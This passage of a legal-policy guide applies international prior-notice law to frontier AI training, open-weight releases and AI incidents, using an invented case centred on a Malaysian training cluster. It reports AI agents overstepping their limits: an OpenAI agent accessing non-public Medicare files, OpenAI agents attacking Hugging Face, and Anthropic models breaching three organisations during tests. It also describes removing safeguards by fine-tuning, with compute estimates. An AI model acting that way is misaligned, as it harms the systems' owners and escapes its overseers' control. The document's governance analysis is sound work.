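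The 2023 agreement on biodiversity in the high seas adds an earlier deadline. According to SPREP's *Use of Marine Biological Diversity of Areas Beyond National Jurisdiction* (2025), a fact sheet from the Pacific islands' environment programme, states must make sure that detailed information reaches the clearing-house at least six months before anyone collects marine genetic resources, such as the genes of deep-sea organisms. This duty applies to the activity whether or not anyone has found a risk of harm. An equivalent rule for AI could require a clearing-house entry before any training run above a set amount of computation. A state of origin could not then avoid notifying others by concluding that the model was safe.

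Under the agreement's separate rules for environmental assessment, the planning state must screen an activity if it may have more than a minor or transitory effect, or if its effects are "unknown or poorly understood", and the threshold for a full assessment is higher (SPREP). A full assessment must include public notification and consultation, which article 32 covers (Centre for International Law, *2023 BBNJ Agreement*, 2023). The words "poorly understood" fit frontier training better than the ILC wording does, because developers often discover what a model can do only after training it.

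States could register every large AI training run before it starts, send a draft assessment to all members if the screening raises concerns, and set up an emergency contact network for escapes. They would have to negotiate this system, and none of the four treaties requires them to use it for AI. Until they agree on one, a state of origin can approximate it by sending notices through its embassies and publishing a summary.

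### The recipients in the invented case

Malaysia has to decide which states to notify about the Chinese developer's training run. Suppose the assessment identifies three dangers: the model may be able to find flaws in one brand of power station control software, it may help someone design a pathogen, and an agent may escape during tests on the Malaysian cluster.

In this example, Malaysia starts with the control software. The vendor's records show that power companies in Thailand, Kenya and Chile use it. Malaysia then looks for countries that depend on those three and finds that Cambodia buys much of its electricity from Thailand.

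If the pathogen event occurred, many people would die in almost every country, so Malaysia puts all states on the list. The ILC articles may not oblige Malaysia to warn them about misuse, but adding the warning to a notice it is already sending takes little effort.

The states Malaysia should notify about the agent tests depend on whether the cluster has an outside connection. Without one, an escaped agent is unlikely to reach another country. If the developer wants to connect the cluster, Malaysia should first get a list of the online services and accounts the agent will be able to use, and also notify the states that host or depend on them.

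| Recipients | Reason | What Malaysia sends |
|---|---|---|
| Thailand, Kenya and Chile | Their power stations use the software | An individual letter with the assessment and the details they need to protect the power stations |
| Cambodia | It depends on Thai electricity | An individual letter with the assessment and an estimate of the possible loss of supply, but no details of the software flaws |
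| China and Singapore | They may be states of origin, but the model could harm them too | The general notice, and the full assessment so that they can check it |
| All other states | The pathogen could reach them | A general notice with the type and extent of the possible harm, a plain summary of the assessment, the planned dates and a contact point |

China and Singapore belong on the list of affected states because a state that shares the duty to warn can also be at risk. The countries along the Nord Stream 2 route treated each other as affected for the same reason. If Malaysia has no diplomatic relations with an affected state, such as Israel, it can ask a third state to deliver the notice.

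Malaysia should send everything before it issues the permit and give the recipients up to six months to reply. The general notice should ask each government whether its power companies use the type of software at risk. If Peru says they do, Malaysia should send Peru the same letter it sent Chile. If Malaysia learns of another affected state only after training has begun, it must notify that state as soon as it reasonably can.

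## Published weights and the states that become involved later

In the invented case, the Chinese developer publishes the model's weights after training. Copies may then be running in any country, and no government can recall them. Users can also get round a released model's safeguards with cleverly worded requests or by *fine-tuning*, which means training it further on a small set of examples (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025, *Beyond the Binary*).

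A warning therefore has to arrive before the upload. Publication also needs its own assessment and permit, even if the state approved the training. The assessors should test the model with its safeguards removed, since they must expect someone to remove them.

Giving affected states six months to reply is a serious burden for developers. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*, Chinese companies publish capable models every few months, so a new model could be out of date before the replies arrived. The developer could reduce the delay by giving notice during training. While it waits, it could also offer the model as an online service, which it could shut down if another government pointed out a danger.

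### The chain of later acts

The territorial state of origin for the publication is China if the developer uploads the weights from its saved copy there, or Malaysia if the engineers send the files straight from the Malaysian cluster. A developer can change the route in minutes, so the two governments should agree beforehand that China will give the notice.

Other people's acts come next, and some of them are new activities with their own states of origin.

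| Later act | Is it a new activity? | State of origin |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting the download | Usually part of the publication | Possibly the state where the platform's servers are, alongside the first state |
| Running a copy | Yes | The state where the computers are |
| Further training | Yes, if it raises or changes the risk | The state where the training happens |
| Offering the model as a service | Yes | The state where the servers are |
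| Publishing an altered version | Yes | The state from which the modifier uploads it |

**Hosting** is the least clear case. A platform can refuse a file or take it down, which may do some good in the first hours, before many people have copies. The platform's state should therefore share the duty if it knew or should have known of the danger, even though the developer decides to publish and the platform could say that it only delivers files. A platform could not reasonably check every small model, but a model with two trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes even at one byte per parameter. The platform would notice an upload of that size and could ask for the developer's risk assessment.

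Running a copy creates a new state of origin even if the user runs it without modifying it. If a shipping company in Brazil uses a downloaded agent to manage its orders and the agent breaks into a port's computers in Portugal, Brazil is the state of origin because the agent ran there. Brazil may still have met its duty of due diligence, which does not require a government to watch every private computer.

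A company that **offers a published model as a service** controls its customers' access to that service. If a Japanese company serves a Chinese model from Japan, the Japanese company can cut off a dangerous user, but the original developer cannot. An official may first have to find out where the model came from. Homeland Security Newswire reports that the configuration files of Rakuten AI 3.0, a Japanese model with some government funding, showed that it was built on the Chinese model DeepSeek V3. Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion, is built on Alibaba's Qwen.

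Export law is a poor guide to these distinctions, because governments use it for other purposes and a service can endanger another country whether or not its home state calls it an export. Under China's proposed export rules, deploying a restricted model on foreign infrastructure would count as an export, but giving foreigners access through an app would not, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). The United States took a broader view in June 2026, when it required a licence for any foreigner's access to two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality and disabled both models worldwide, according to Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026). The US government had withdrawn the order by early July, according to a trade bulletin from Shenzhen's commerce promotion centre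 (2026).

### The EU's one-third test

Further training can mean anything from a few hours' work to a project almost as large as the original. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI models suggest that a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself, with duties under the EU's AI Act, if the modification uses more than one third of the original training computation. This threshold is only indicative, and an official should check the current guidelines before relying on it.

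ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), citing Epoch AI, puts the largest Chinese training runs at roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations. For an original model of that size, the threshold would be about 6.7 × 10²⁴. Three invented modifiers would fare as follows:

| Modification | Operations | Share of the original | New provider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Japanese company retrains the model for Japanese customers | 8 × 10²⁴ | 40% | Yes |
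| A South Korean company adapts it for factory work | 2 × 10²⁴ | 10% | No |
| A Brazilian group trains it to ignore its safeguards | 6 × 10¹⁸ | 0.00003% | No |

The Brazilian figure assumes 10,000 example conversations of 1,000 tokens each, and a model that uses 100 billion of its parameters for each token. At six operations per parameter per token, the total is 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, or about a millionth of the threshold. An Nvidia H100 chip running at 40% of its peak speed could do this in about four hours, although a model this large would have to be spread over several chips.

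The Brazilian group's change may still be the most dangerous. The original model might be able to help someone attack a power station but refuse to, and the group would have removed that refusal. The Japanese company could use over a million times as much computation without adding any dangerous ability.

The test can also miss a series of changes. Suppose five companies each take the previous company's version and add training equal to 10% of the original model's training. The last version has had 50% more training than the original, but none of the five has passed the threshold if each counts only the training it added.

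The European Commission needed a simple way to decide which companies have a provider's duties in the EU market, but an official looking for a state of origin has to consider risk. A modification above the one-third threshold is a good reason to require an assessment, but a smaller one should also need an assessment if it removes safeguards, adds dangerous training data or lets the model act on outside systems. Article 6's rule on fresh permission supports this.

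### Whether the first state answers for later copies

China could argue that later users break the causal link between publication and harm. It did not choose the Brazilian group's training data or ask anyone to attack a power station. The people who did these things acted freely, knew their own purposes and were under other governments' authority. If China had to answer for all of them, its responsibility would have no obvious limit.

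The law on AI companies' own liability doesn't settle the matter either. Tran describes a Southeast Asian company that builds a medical chatbot on Meta's published Llama models. If the chatbot gives false health information, the company's liability is fairly clear, but Meta's is unsettled.

An affected state would reply that publication made the later acts possible, and that China was the last government that could have prevented all of them with one decision. The Alabama arbitration gives this argument some support. The *Alabama* was unarmed when it left Britain, took on its guns near the Azores, and attacked American merchant ships under Confederate command. The tribunal still held Britain responsible for failing to stop it leaving. But Britain had specific duties as a neutral, and the United States had warned it about the ship, whereas a government that lets a developer publish weights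 does not know who will download them.

Much of this dispute concerns compensation after an attack. For prior notice, the official needs to know only whether an informed observer at the time of publication would have seen a risk of significant harm. Foreseeability is therefore more important than the number of people who acted between publication and the attack.

Misuse can be foreseeable even if nobody can predict which user will be responsible. Suppose a million people download a model and each has an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of using it for a serious attack. The expected number of attackers is ten, and the chance of there being none is about 1 in 22,000.

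Researchers at the security company CrowdStrike have also said that hackers used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries, according to Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* reports that China's commerce ministry has warned that AI technology for generating malicious code could threaten humanity's "shared security" if non-state actors obtained it. The ministry was not talking about every published model, but its warning would make it hard for China to claim that the misuse of a model with strong hacking abilities was unforeseeable.

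Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* goes further and calls the risks of ordinary use "significant, likely and foreseeable". This claim is an argument for regulation but is too general to show that a particular model needs a warning.

A deliberate attack does not fall within the ILC articles just because it was foreseeable, since the articles cover only harm caused through an activity's physical consequences. The case against the first state is strongest when an unaltered agent causes damage during ordinary work. The user chose to run the agent but not to harm anyone, and the flaw was already in the published weights. If the developer could have found the flaw by testing, the first state should have required those tests and warned others.

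The case for holding the first developer's state responsible is weaker if a modifier gave the model a new ability, for instance by training it on private laboratory data about viruses. The modifier's state then has better knowledge and a clearer duty. Removing safeguards is an intermediate case, because the dangerous ability came from the first developer but the modifier decided to release it without limits. Each state should answer for its own part, and China can't rely on safeguards that a small group can remove in an afternoon.

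A developer may also object that its model adds no risk because a similar one is already available. The assessment should take this seriously, since an attacker gains little from a second model with the same abilities. But the developer should have to show that the earlier model is as capable and as easy to run as its own. Otherwise each company could justify a slightly more dangerous model by pointing to the previous one.

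The first state still has a role after the upload. If China later learns of a serious flaw, it should tell the states it notified before. It is debatable whether the ILC articles require this, because their duty to keep exchanging information applies while the activity is under way. China could argue that publication ended when the upload finished, but that is harder to defend while the developer still offers the download.

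### The leading models and the attempts to restrict them

China is the home state that matters most for published weights. Homeland Security Newswire describes China's collection of open-weight models as the largest in the world. The strongest of these models include Kimi K3, which Moonshot launched in July 2026, and GLM-5.3, which Z.AI published in August. Business Standard reports that people saw Kimi K3 as a major step towards closing the gap with Anthropic's and OpenAI's closed models.

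The gap in training computation is still large. The biggest Chinese runs, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, used less than a twentieth of what Epoch AI's figures imply for Grok 4. The gap in ability is probably smaller. ChinaTalk explains that Chinese developers often build large models that use only a small part of their network for each task, so training computation understates these models' ability.

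On 16 October 2026 China proposed new limits on technology exports in MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), a joint announcement by its commerce and science ministries. Akin reports that exporters would need a licence for the weights and other core technology of a model that meets any one of these conditions:

- its training used at least 10²⁶ operations
- it has at least two trillion parameters
- it ranks in the global top ten for certain capabilities

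According to ChinaTalk, no released Chinese model had reached the first threshold by 20 October, and only four, including Kimi K3, had reached the second. Developers could avoid the second threshold by building slightly smaller models. They also have a reason to publish before the rule becomes final, because the proposal exempts technology that is already public.

China's commerce ministry promises automatic licensing for open-source releases. Global Times says this will let exports go ahead upon registration. That leaves no time for other governments to study an assessment. China would have a permit procedure before publication, as article 6 requires, but it would not include the notice and waiting period under article 8.

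Under a temporary registration requirement already in force, exporters must tell the commerce ministry who will receive the technology, where it is going and what it is for, although a public download has no single recipient. ChinaTalk notes that the form also covers exports without a contract, which may refer to open-sourcing. An account affiliated with Chinese state television said on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026). The AsiaOne headline *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026) calls this an approval, but the measure requires only registration.

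Registration makes it harder for China to say that it did not know a company was about to publish. The ministry could add a risk assessment to the form and withhold the automatic licence until it had notified other states. It is uncertain whether the ministry wants to do this. Webster (2026) argued in August, in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance openness against control. Thorbecke thinks, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, that Beijing is letting the flow of models continue while making clear that it could stop it.

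Some Chinese companies have voluntarily become more cautious. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights, and that Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before release. Z.AI came closest to giving prior notice, because it told organisations about vulnerabilities in their systems before publishing GLM-5.3. Similar warnings sent through governments would also reach organisations the company does not know.

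The United States has done little to restrict the publication of model weights. Its January 2025 rule on exports of weights, since rescinded, excluded published weights, as the forum post *The Open Weight Paradox* points out. According to The Vanguard USA, the government never enforced the rule.

American debate has focused on keeping Chinese models out. The United States had no general ban as of October, and Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, describes narrower measures such as bans on government purchases. Lawfare, an online publication on law and security, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table". Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models.

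Business Standard quotes a source at a Chinese AI laboratory who thinks Congress might make it illegal to download and deploy the models. Such a law could discourage American businesses from using them, but copies in other countries would keep working, and an attacker there could still use them against the United States.

### The states involved in the invented case

Suppose the Chinese developer uploads the weights from China to an American hosting platform, and the three modifiers then produce their own versions. The Japanese company offers its version as a service, the South Korean company uses its version in its own factories, and the Brazilian group publishes a version without safeguards.

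| State | Its part in the case | What it should do |
|---|---|---|
| China | Territorial state of origin for the first publication | Assess the model without its safeguards and notify all states before the upload |
| United States | Possible second state of origin through the hosting platform | Make sure the platform asks for the assessment and can remove the files quickly |
| Japan | State of origin for the retraining and the service | Require a new assessment and make sure the company can cut off customers |
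| South Korea | State of origin for the adaptation and use, if they carry a significant risk | Require an assessment if the model can control machinery or reach outside systems |
| Brazil | State of origin for the altered version | If it learns of the plan in time, stop the upload; otherwise warn other states |

Malaysia has no separate duty for the publication because the files were released from China. But the developer planned to publish from the start, so Malaysia should have included publication in its assessment before training. If it did, China can build on that assessment and concentrate on what the finished model can do.

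Suppose someone in Kenya then uses the Brazilian version to attack power stations in Chile. Chile can ask Kenya what it did to prevent attacks from its territory, and ask Brazil whether it knew about the altered version. Chile can also ask China for the assessment it made before publication. If China tested the model only with its safeguards on, the Brazilian group's part in the attack would not excuse China's failure to test it with them off.

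## Correcting a missing or wrong identification

Suppose Malaysia notifies nobody about the Chinese developer's training run, or notifies other states but not Kenya. Kenya can complain before any attack occurs. Article 11 of the ILC articles sets out what a state can do when it has received no notice.

### The procedure for an overlooked state

Kenyan officials read in a trade magazine that the developer is about to train a frontier model on the Malaysian cluster. They know that Kenyan power stations use a brand of control software in which the developer's last model could find flaws. They can then proceed as follows:

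1. Kenya checks that it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that the activity may put it at risk of significant harm. The International Law Commission required a serious and substantiated belief, not just a vague fear.
2. Kenya asks Malaysia to apply article 8, the article on notification, and attaches a documented explanation of its grounds.
3. Malaysia takes a "second look" at its own assessment. If it still thinks that it owes Kenya no notice, it must say so within a reasonable time and document its reasons.
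4. If the reasons do not satisfy Kenya, it can request consultations, which must begin promptly.
5. During the consultations, Kenya can ask Malaysia to reduce the risk. Malaysia must then arrange "appropriate and feasible" measures and, where appropriate, suspend the activity for a reasonable period.

The request does not accuse Malaysia of breaking the law. The Commission recognised that a state may have assessed an activity in good faith and found no risk to others. Kenya's embassy should say this in its letter, because a government that doesn't feel accused is more likely to reopen its assessment.

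Kenya's main difficulty is evidence. The Commission asked for solid grounds because the procedure can end in a suspension, but the developer holds the best evidence about a new model. On a strict reading of article 11, Kenya would need the assessment before it could ask for it. But if a bare claim of fear were enough, any government could use the article to delay a rival's training runs or try to learn its secrets. Published test results for the developer's previous model, evidence that the new run will use more computation, and a list of exposed Kenyan power stations should together be enough. Kenya can also carry out its own assessment, as the Commission mentioned in its commentary on article 13.

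The procedure may also be too slow. Article 11 sets no fixed deadline for Malaysia's reply, and the duty to suspend arises only during consultations. If the run lasts ten weeks, and Malaysia takes six weeks to reply and two more to arrange a meeting, only two weeks of training remain. Kenya should propose dates in its first letter. It should also ask Malaysia to keep the model off the internet and prevent its release until the talks end, which Malaysia could do without stopping the training.

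Kenya might also write to the wrong government. Territory comes first in the ILC tests, so Kenya should address its letter to Malaysia and send copies to China and Singapore as possible states of origin. If Malaysia replies that the developer has moved the run to Indonesia, Kenya can ask Indonesia next. If Malaysia and China each name the other as the state of origin, Kenya should get both answers in writing and invite the two governments to a joint meeting.

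### States identified after the work has begun

A state of origin sometimes learns of another affected state only after it has authorised the activity. Under the International Law Commission's commentary on article 8, the state of origin must then notify that state as soon as it has the information and has had a reasonable time to work out which states are concerned.

This rule applies when a government could not identify every affected state "despite all its efforts and diligence". Suppose tests in the fourth week of training show that the model can also disrupt a type of water-treatment equipment, and Malaysia learns from the vendor's records that Jordan and Morocco use it. Malaysia can notify them late without having broken the rule. If Malaysia had known about the equipment from the start and never asked the vendor who used it, Malaysia would still have to notify both states, but the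 late notice would not excuse the earlier failure.

Jordan and Morocco have lost the chance to reply before Malaysia decides on the permit. They can still request consultations, which the Commission expected to take place during some activities as well as before them. However, the express duty to suspend work on request appears only in article 11, which covers states that received no notice. Jordan could reasonably argue that a late letter should not leave a state with weaker rights than no letter would. Malaysia can avoid this dispute by including in the developer's permit a right to pause the run.

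Under article 12, as the Centre for International Law reproduces it, the duty to share information also continues for as long as the states concerned consider it appropriate, "even after the activity is terminated". The Commission had in mind activities whose remains need monitoring, such as those that produce nuclear waste. Published weights fit this description well. If China argued that its duty to report new flaws ended when the upload finished, the best reply would be to quote this part of article 12.

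### The Bystroe Canal inquiry

States may also disagree about whether one of them is affected. Ukraine and Romania disagreed about this over a deep-water shipping route through the Danube delta, even though the route was almost on their border. When Ukraine began work on it in 2004, Romania and the European Commission objected that nobody had assessed its environmental effects.

Romania asked for an inquiry into the canal under the Espoo Convention, which provides for one when countries can't agree on whether a project is likely to cause significant cross-border harm. The inquiry commission was at work from January 2005, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine and Romania resolve 20-year dispute over Danube-Black Sea canal* (2023). The Council of Europe dates the commission's findings to 10 July 2006. The commission found unanimously that the canal would have significant adverse effects across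 the border, including a change in how the Danube's flow divided between two of its branches.

That settled whether Romania was an affected state, but Ukraine went ahead with the canal. Danube Watch's *Work resumes on Bystroe Canal* (2006) reports that a dredger returned on 4 November 2006, less than four months after the findings. In January 2010 Ukraine sent Romania an environmental assessment as an annex to its "final decision", according to the Government of Romania's *Proposed navigable waterway in the Bystroe Estuary (Danube delta)* (2012), although the assessment was supposed to inform that decision.

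In December 2020 the parties to the Espoo Convention were still asking Ukraine to bring the canal project into full compliance "without delay", according to a text reproduced by EPL, a Ukrainian environmental group. *Ukraine, Romania solve 20-year-old dispute over Danube-Black Sea canal* (The Kyiv Independent, 2023) reports that Ukraine's environment minister announced a settlement only in December 2023. Establishing that Romania was affected had taken a year and a half, and ending the dispute took another 17 years.

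Article 19 of the ILC articles contains a similar procedure. If the states in a dispute can't agree within six months on how to settle it, any of them can demand an impartial fact-finding commission. Each side nominates one member, and those two choose a chair of another nationality. If they haven't chosen one within three months, either side can ask the UN Secretary-General to do so. A state can't block the inquiry by refusing to nominate anyone, because the Secretary-General can then appoint one person to act as the whole commission. The states must consider the commission's report in good faith, but they don't have to accept it.

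Article 19 also allows for several complainants. If Thailand, Kenya and Chile brought a dispute against Malaysia and could not agree on a common member, each could nominate its own. Malaysia could then nominate three members, and the chair would bring the commission to seven.

This would be far too slow for a training run. Nine months could pass before the commission had a chair, and an inquiry as long as the one on the Danube would bring the total to 27 months. Because the ILC articles are not a treaty, Malaysia could also decline to take part, whereas the Espoo Convention bound both Romania and Ukraine. Governments that expect such disputes would do better to agree on a panel of experts in advance and give it a few weeks to report.

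The evidence would also be harder to examine, because experts can measure a river for themselves, but the record of what an AI agent did is in the developer's logs. In the week before an Australian parliamentary hearing on AI, OpenAI said it was reviewing about 50 petabytes of data on possible incidents, using some 7,000 dedicated chips at a cost of over $500,000 a day, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Three fact-finders could not repeat that work, so they would have to question the engineers and check samples. The original permit should therefore require the developer to keep its logs.

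### The Medicare incident

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent's task was to research medical spending as part of an internal OpenAI evaluation.

On 23 November, the government tabled in parliament almost 100 pages of messages about the incident. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, an article in the Australian Computer Society's magazine Information Age, reconstructs who knew what from these messages. Dates in the table are in eastern Australian time.

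| Date | Who learned of the access | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | Nobody, as far as the documents show | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team, through a review of past agent runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, but nobody there notices | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's cybersecurity staff, in a daily check of the inbox | 84 |
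| 15 September | The Australian Signals Directorate, a digital intelligence agency | 88 |
| 17 September | The office of the minister for government services | 90 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and the National Cyber Security Coordinator | 92 |

OpenAI's email came 83 days after the access, with both dates in the same time zone. Some accounts date the access to 18 June, which gives 84 days, but that date is in American time and the email's date of 10 September is in Australian time.

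OpenAI notified the victim through an inbox meant for security tips from the public, and the victim's staff passed the news up through their own government. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a republished news report, says that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the government received formal notice. The meeting suggests that OpenAI could have reached a minister directly, though it does not prove that Altman knew of the breach.

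Australia was responsible for part of the delay. Nine days passed between the email and the call to the prime minister's office, and the government's systems had not detected the access. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would also examine that failure, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at the parliamentary hearing that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email.

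ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed its own delay to "validating and investigating the facts". Kwon later told the hearing that the company had learned to give notice even when it had only partial information. This approach is closer to the ILC rule requiring states to report an emergency without delay. The rule does not bind OpenAI, but it is a sensible standard for a company too.

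### The missing state of origin

Nobody appears to have said publicly where the agent ran. OpenAI's security team is in San Francisco, but the servers could have been in another U.S. state or country. If they were in the United States, the United States was the territorial state of origin. If they were elsewhere, the host state was the territorial state of origin, and the United States is a possible second state of origin through its jurisdiction over OpenAI.

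The timeline of the first nine days includes messages between OpenAI and Australian officials but none from the US government, and no US role appears to have become public since. The US government may not have known about the breach before the Australian government did.

It would be hard to show that the United States had broken a duty to notify. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Marles called the impact "relatively minor" and that the agent obtained aggregate statistics and internal file names. This is hardly significant harm, and a data leak may not count as a physical consequence. However, an assessment before the test should have covered what the agent could have done, not just what it did. According to Information Age, the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. If it could have reached a hospital's systems as easily as a statistics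 website, the case for prior notice would have been much stronger.

Australia could still use article 11 for future tests. OpenAI's email is good documentary evidence that similar tests may put Australian systems at risk. Australia could ask the United States whether it had assessed such tests, and ask OpenAI which countries' data centres it uses. If OpenAI named a third country, Australia should write to that government too.

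The first account of which systems the agent affected also needed correction. In September Marles described the agent's contacts with three other Australian websites as "entirely normal". In October Information Age reported that OpenAI had confirmed access to data on at least five federal and state websites, some of it non-public. The documents tabled in November show that the agent had also tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, which ran one of the three sites Marles described. A government should check again before it removes anyone from the list of those affected.

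Other governments may have missed similar incidents. OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents in which its agents did things their users had not intended. Each organisation decides whether to tell its government, unless local law requires it to. OpenAI could solve much of this problem by sending each government a list of the organisations it has contacted in that country.

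### What Australia did next

On 10 November Albanese's government accepted all 18 recommendations of an official review into the incident. It published the recommendations but not the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Any finding about where the agent ran therefore remains unpublished.

Albanese described the plan as mandatory reporting by AI companies, but the recommendation is only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting with a deadline. The government plans to introduce a law in 2027 and set up a regulator that can impose penalties. OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament that they would welcome a reporting law and acknowledged that they currently choose whether to give notice, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

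Under such a law, the company would report directly to the country it had harmed, so Australia would get a warning without anyone having to identify the state of origin. This would help considerably when nobody will say where the servers are. Another recommendation is to protect companies that report near misses, which would encourage reporting and could expose a dangerous kind of test before it hurts anyone.

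But the company still has to discover the incident and realise that the victim is Australian. A small country may also have trouble enforcing such a law against a foreign company that earns little there. Reporting laws work best alongside notice between states, since the state of origin can warn other states before the test.

### Hugging Face and the Anthropic intrusions

Hugging Face found out about the July attack before OpenAI did. The attack took place on 11–13 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

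Hugging Face and OpenAI both have their headquarters in the United States, so the incident may have involved only one state. But people all over the world keep files on Hugging Face, and serious damage to those files could have made the users' states affected states too, as with the Kenyan hospital's records in Ireland.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during faulty tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). A government can't tell from the number of organisations whether any of them is in its country. In October Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the Australian inquiry that the company knew of no incidents involving Australian government websites. Other governments can get the same kind of information by asking.

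| Incident | First known notice | Time from access to that notice | Known affected states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare | OpenAI to the victim, a government agency | 83 days | Australia |
| Hugging Face | The victim to the public | 3–5 days | United States, and possibly the states of its users |
| Anthropic's tests | Anthropic to the public | Up to about four months | Unclear from the number of organisations |

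No notice from one state to another appears to have become public in any of the three cases, so these incidents offer little support for the claim that states already treat giving notice of AI incidents as a legal duty. Governments may have notified each other through confidential channels.

### The US-China incident channel

After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September 2026 that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold regular talks on advanced AI, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). The next exchange was due by November.

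The channel could be valuable because many leading developers are American or Chinese. If an agent from one country attacked a power grid in the other, a quick message could explain that the attack was an accident and help prevent retaliation. But the announcement was about incidents, so the channel does not replace notice before a dangerous test or release. The two governments do not appear to have published a definition of an incident or a deadline for reporting one.

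No other state is part of the channel. It would not have helped Australia, because the Medicare incident involved an American company and an Australian website. In the invented case, China could use the channel to warn the United States about the training run, but Malaysia, where the run takes place, would not be included. Thailand, Kenya and Chile would learn nothing from it either.

The United States and China could correct much of this by promising to pass each warning on to any other state that may be affected. The International Atomic Energy Agency already passes on warnings of nuclear accidents in this way. Until the two countries promise to do so, an official should treat a message sent through the channel as notice to one state only.

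### Which states could bring a claim

If Malaysia owed Kenya a notice and did not send it, Kenya can complain as the injured state. It can demand the notice, a promise that Malaysia will not repeat the failure, and compensation for any loss the failure caused.

Other states could also complain if Malaysia owed the duty to the international community as a whole. Under article 48 of the International Law Commission's separate 2001 text on state responsibility, any state may then demand that the breach stop and that the injured state receive reparation. New Zealand, for example, could bring a claim on Kenya's behalf even if the model posed no danger to New Zealand, but it could not ask for compensation for itself.

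The International Court of Justice allowed a claim of this kind in 2022, when it held that the Gambia could sue Myanmar under the Genocide Convention, although the alleged victims had no special connection with the Gambia. It is much less certain that states owe everyone a duty to notify about AI. The Institute of International Law's resolution supports such a duty only for the environment outside national territory, and a letter about Kenya's power stations looks more like something Malaysia owes to Kenya alone.

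Allowing unaffected states to complain on behalf of affected ones would matter most for a danger that reaches only a few states. If a model could spread around the world, every state would be affected and could complain in its own right. Article 11 does not allow complaints on another state's behalf, because a state can use it only if it believes that the activity may harm the state itself.

A state may have the right to complain but no court that can hear the case. In 1995 the International Court of Justice refused to decide Portugal's claim against Australia over East Timor because it would have had to judge the conduct of Indonesia, which had not consented. The Court refused even though it accepted that the right of peoples to self-determination is owed to all. Neither the United States nor China accepts the Court's compulsory jurisdiction, so it could hear a claim against either only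 if a treaty gave it authority or that state agreed to the case. The UN General Assembly could ask the Court for an advisory opinion without either state's consent, but the opinion would not be binding.

A Kenyan power company might have more success in a national court. Under Article 15, states must not discriminate against foreigners at risk when granting access to their courts. The company should therefore be able to seek protection in Malaysia on the same terms as a Malaysian company, although Malaysian law would decide whether it had a valid claim.

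### Signs that an identification has failed

An official should reopen the identification if any of these things happens:

- A government learns of the danger from a news report or from the victim, and not from a state of origin.
- The developer will not say where the model runs, or two governments each name the other as the state of origin.
- Every host state says that the training is below its threshold, but nobody has added up the whole run.
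- The assessment names no affected states although the agent has access to the internet.
- New tests reveal another dangerous ability, but the list of states to notify stays the same.
- The developer finds more victims after it has sent the first notice.
- Nobody with authority to act has confirmed receiving the notice.
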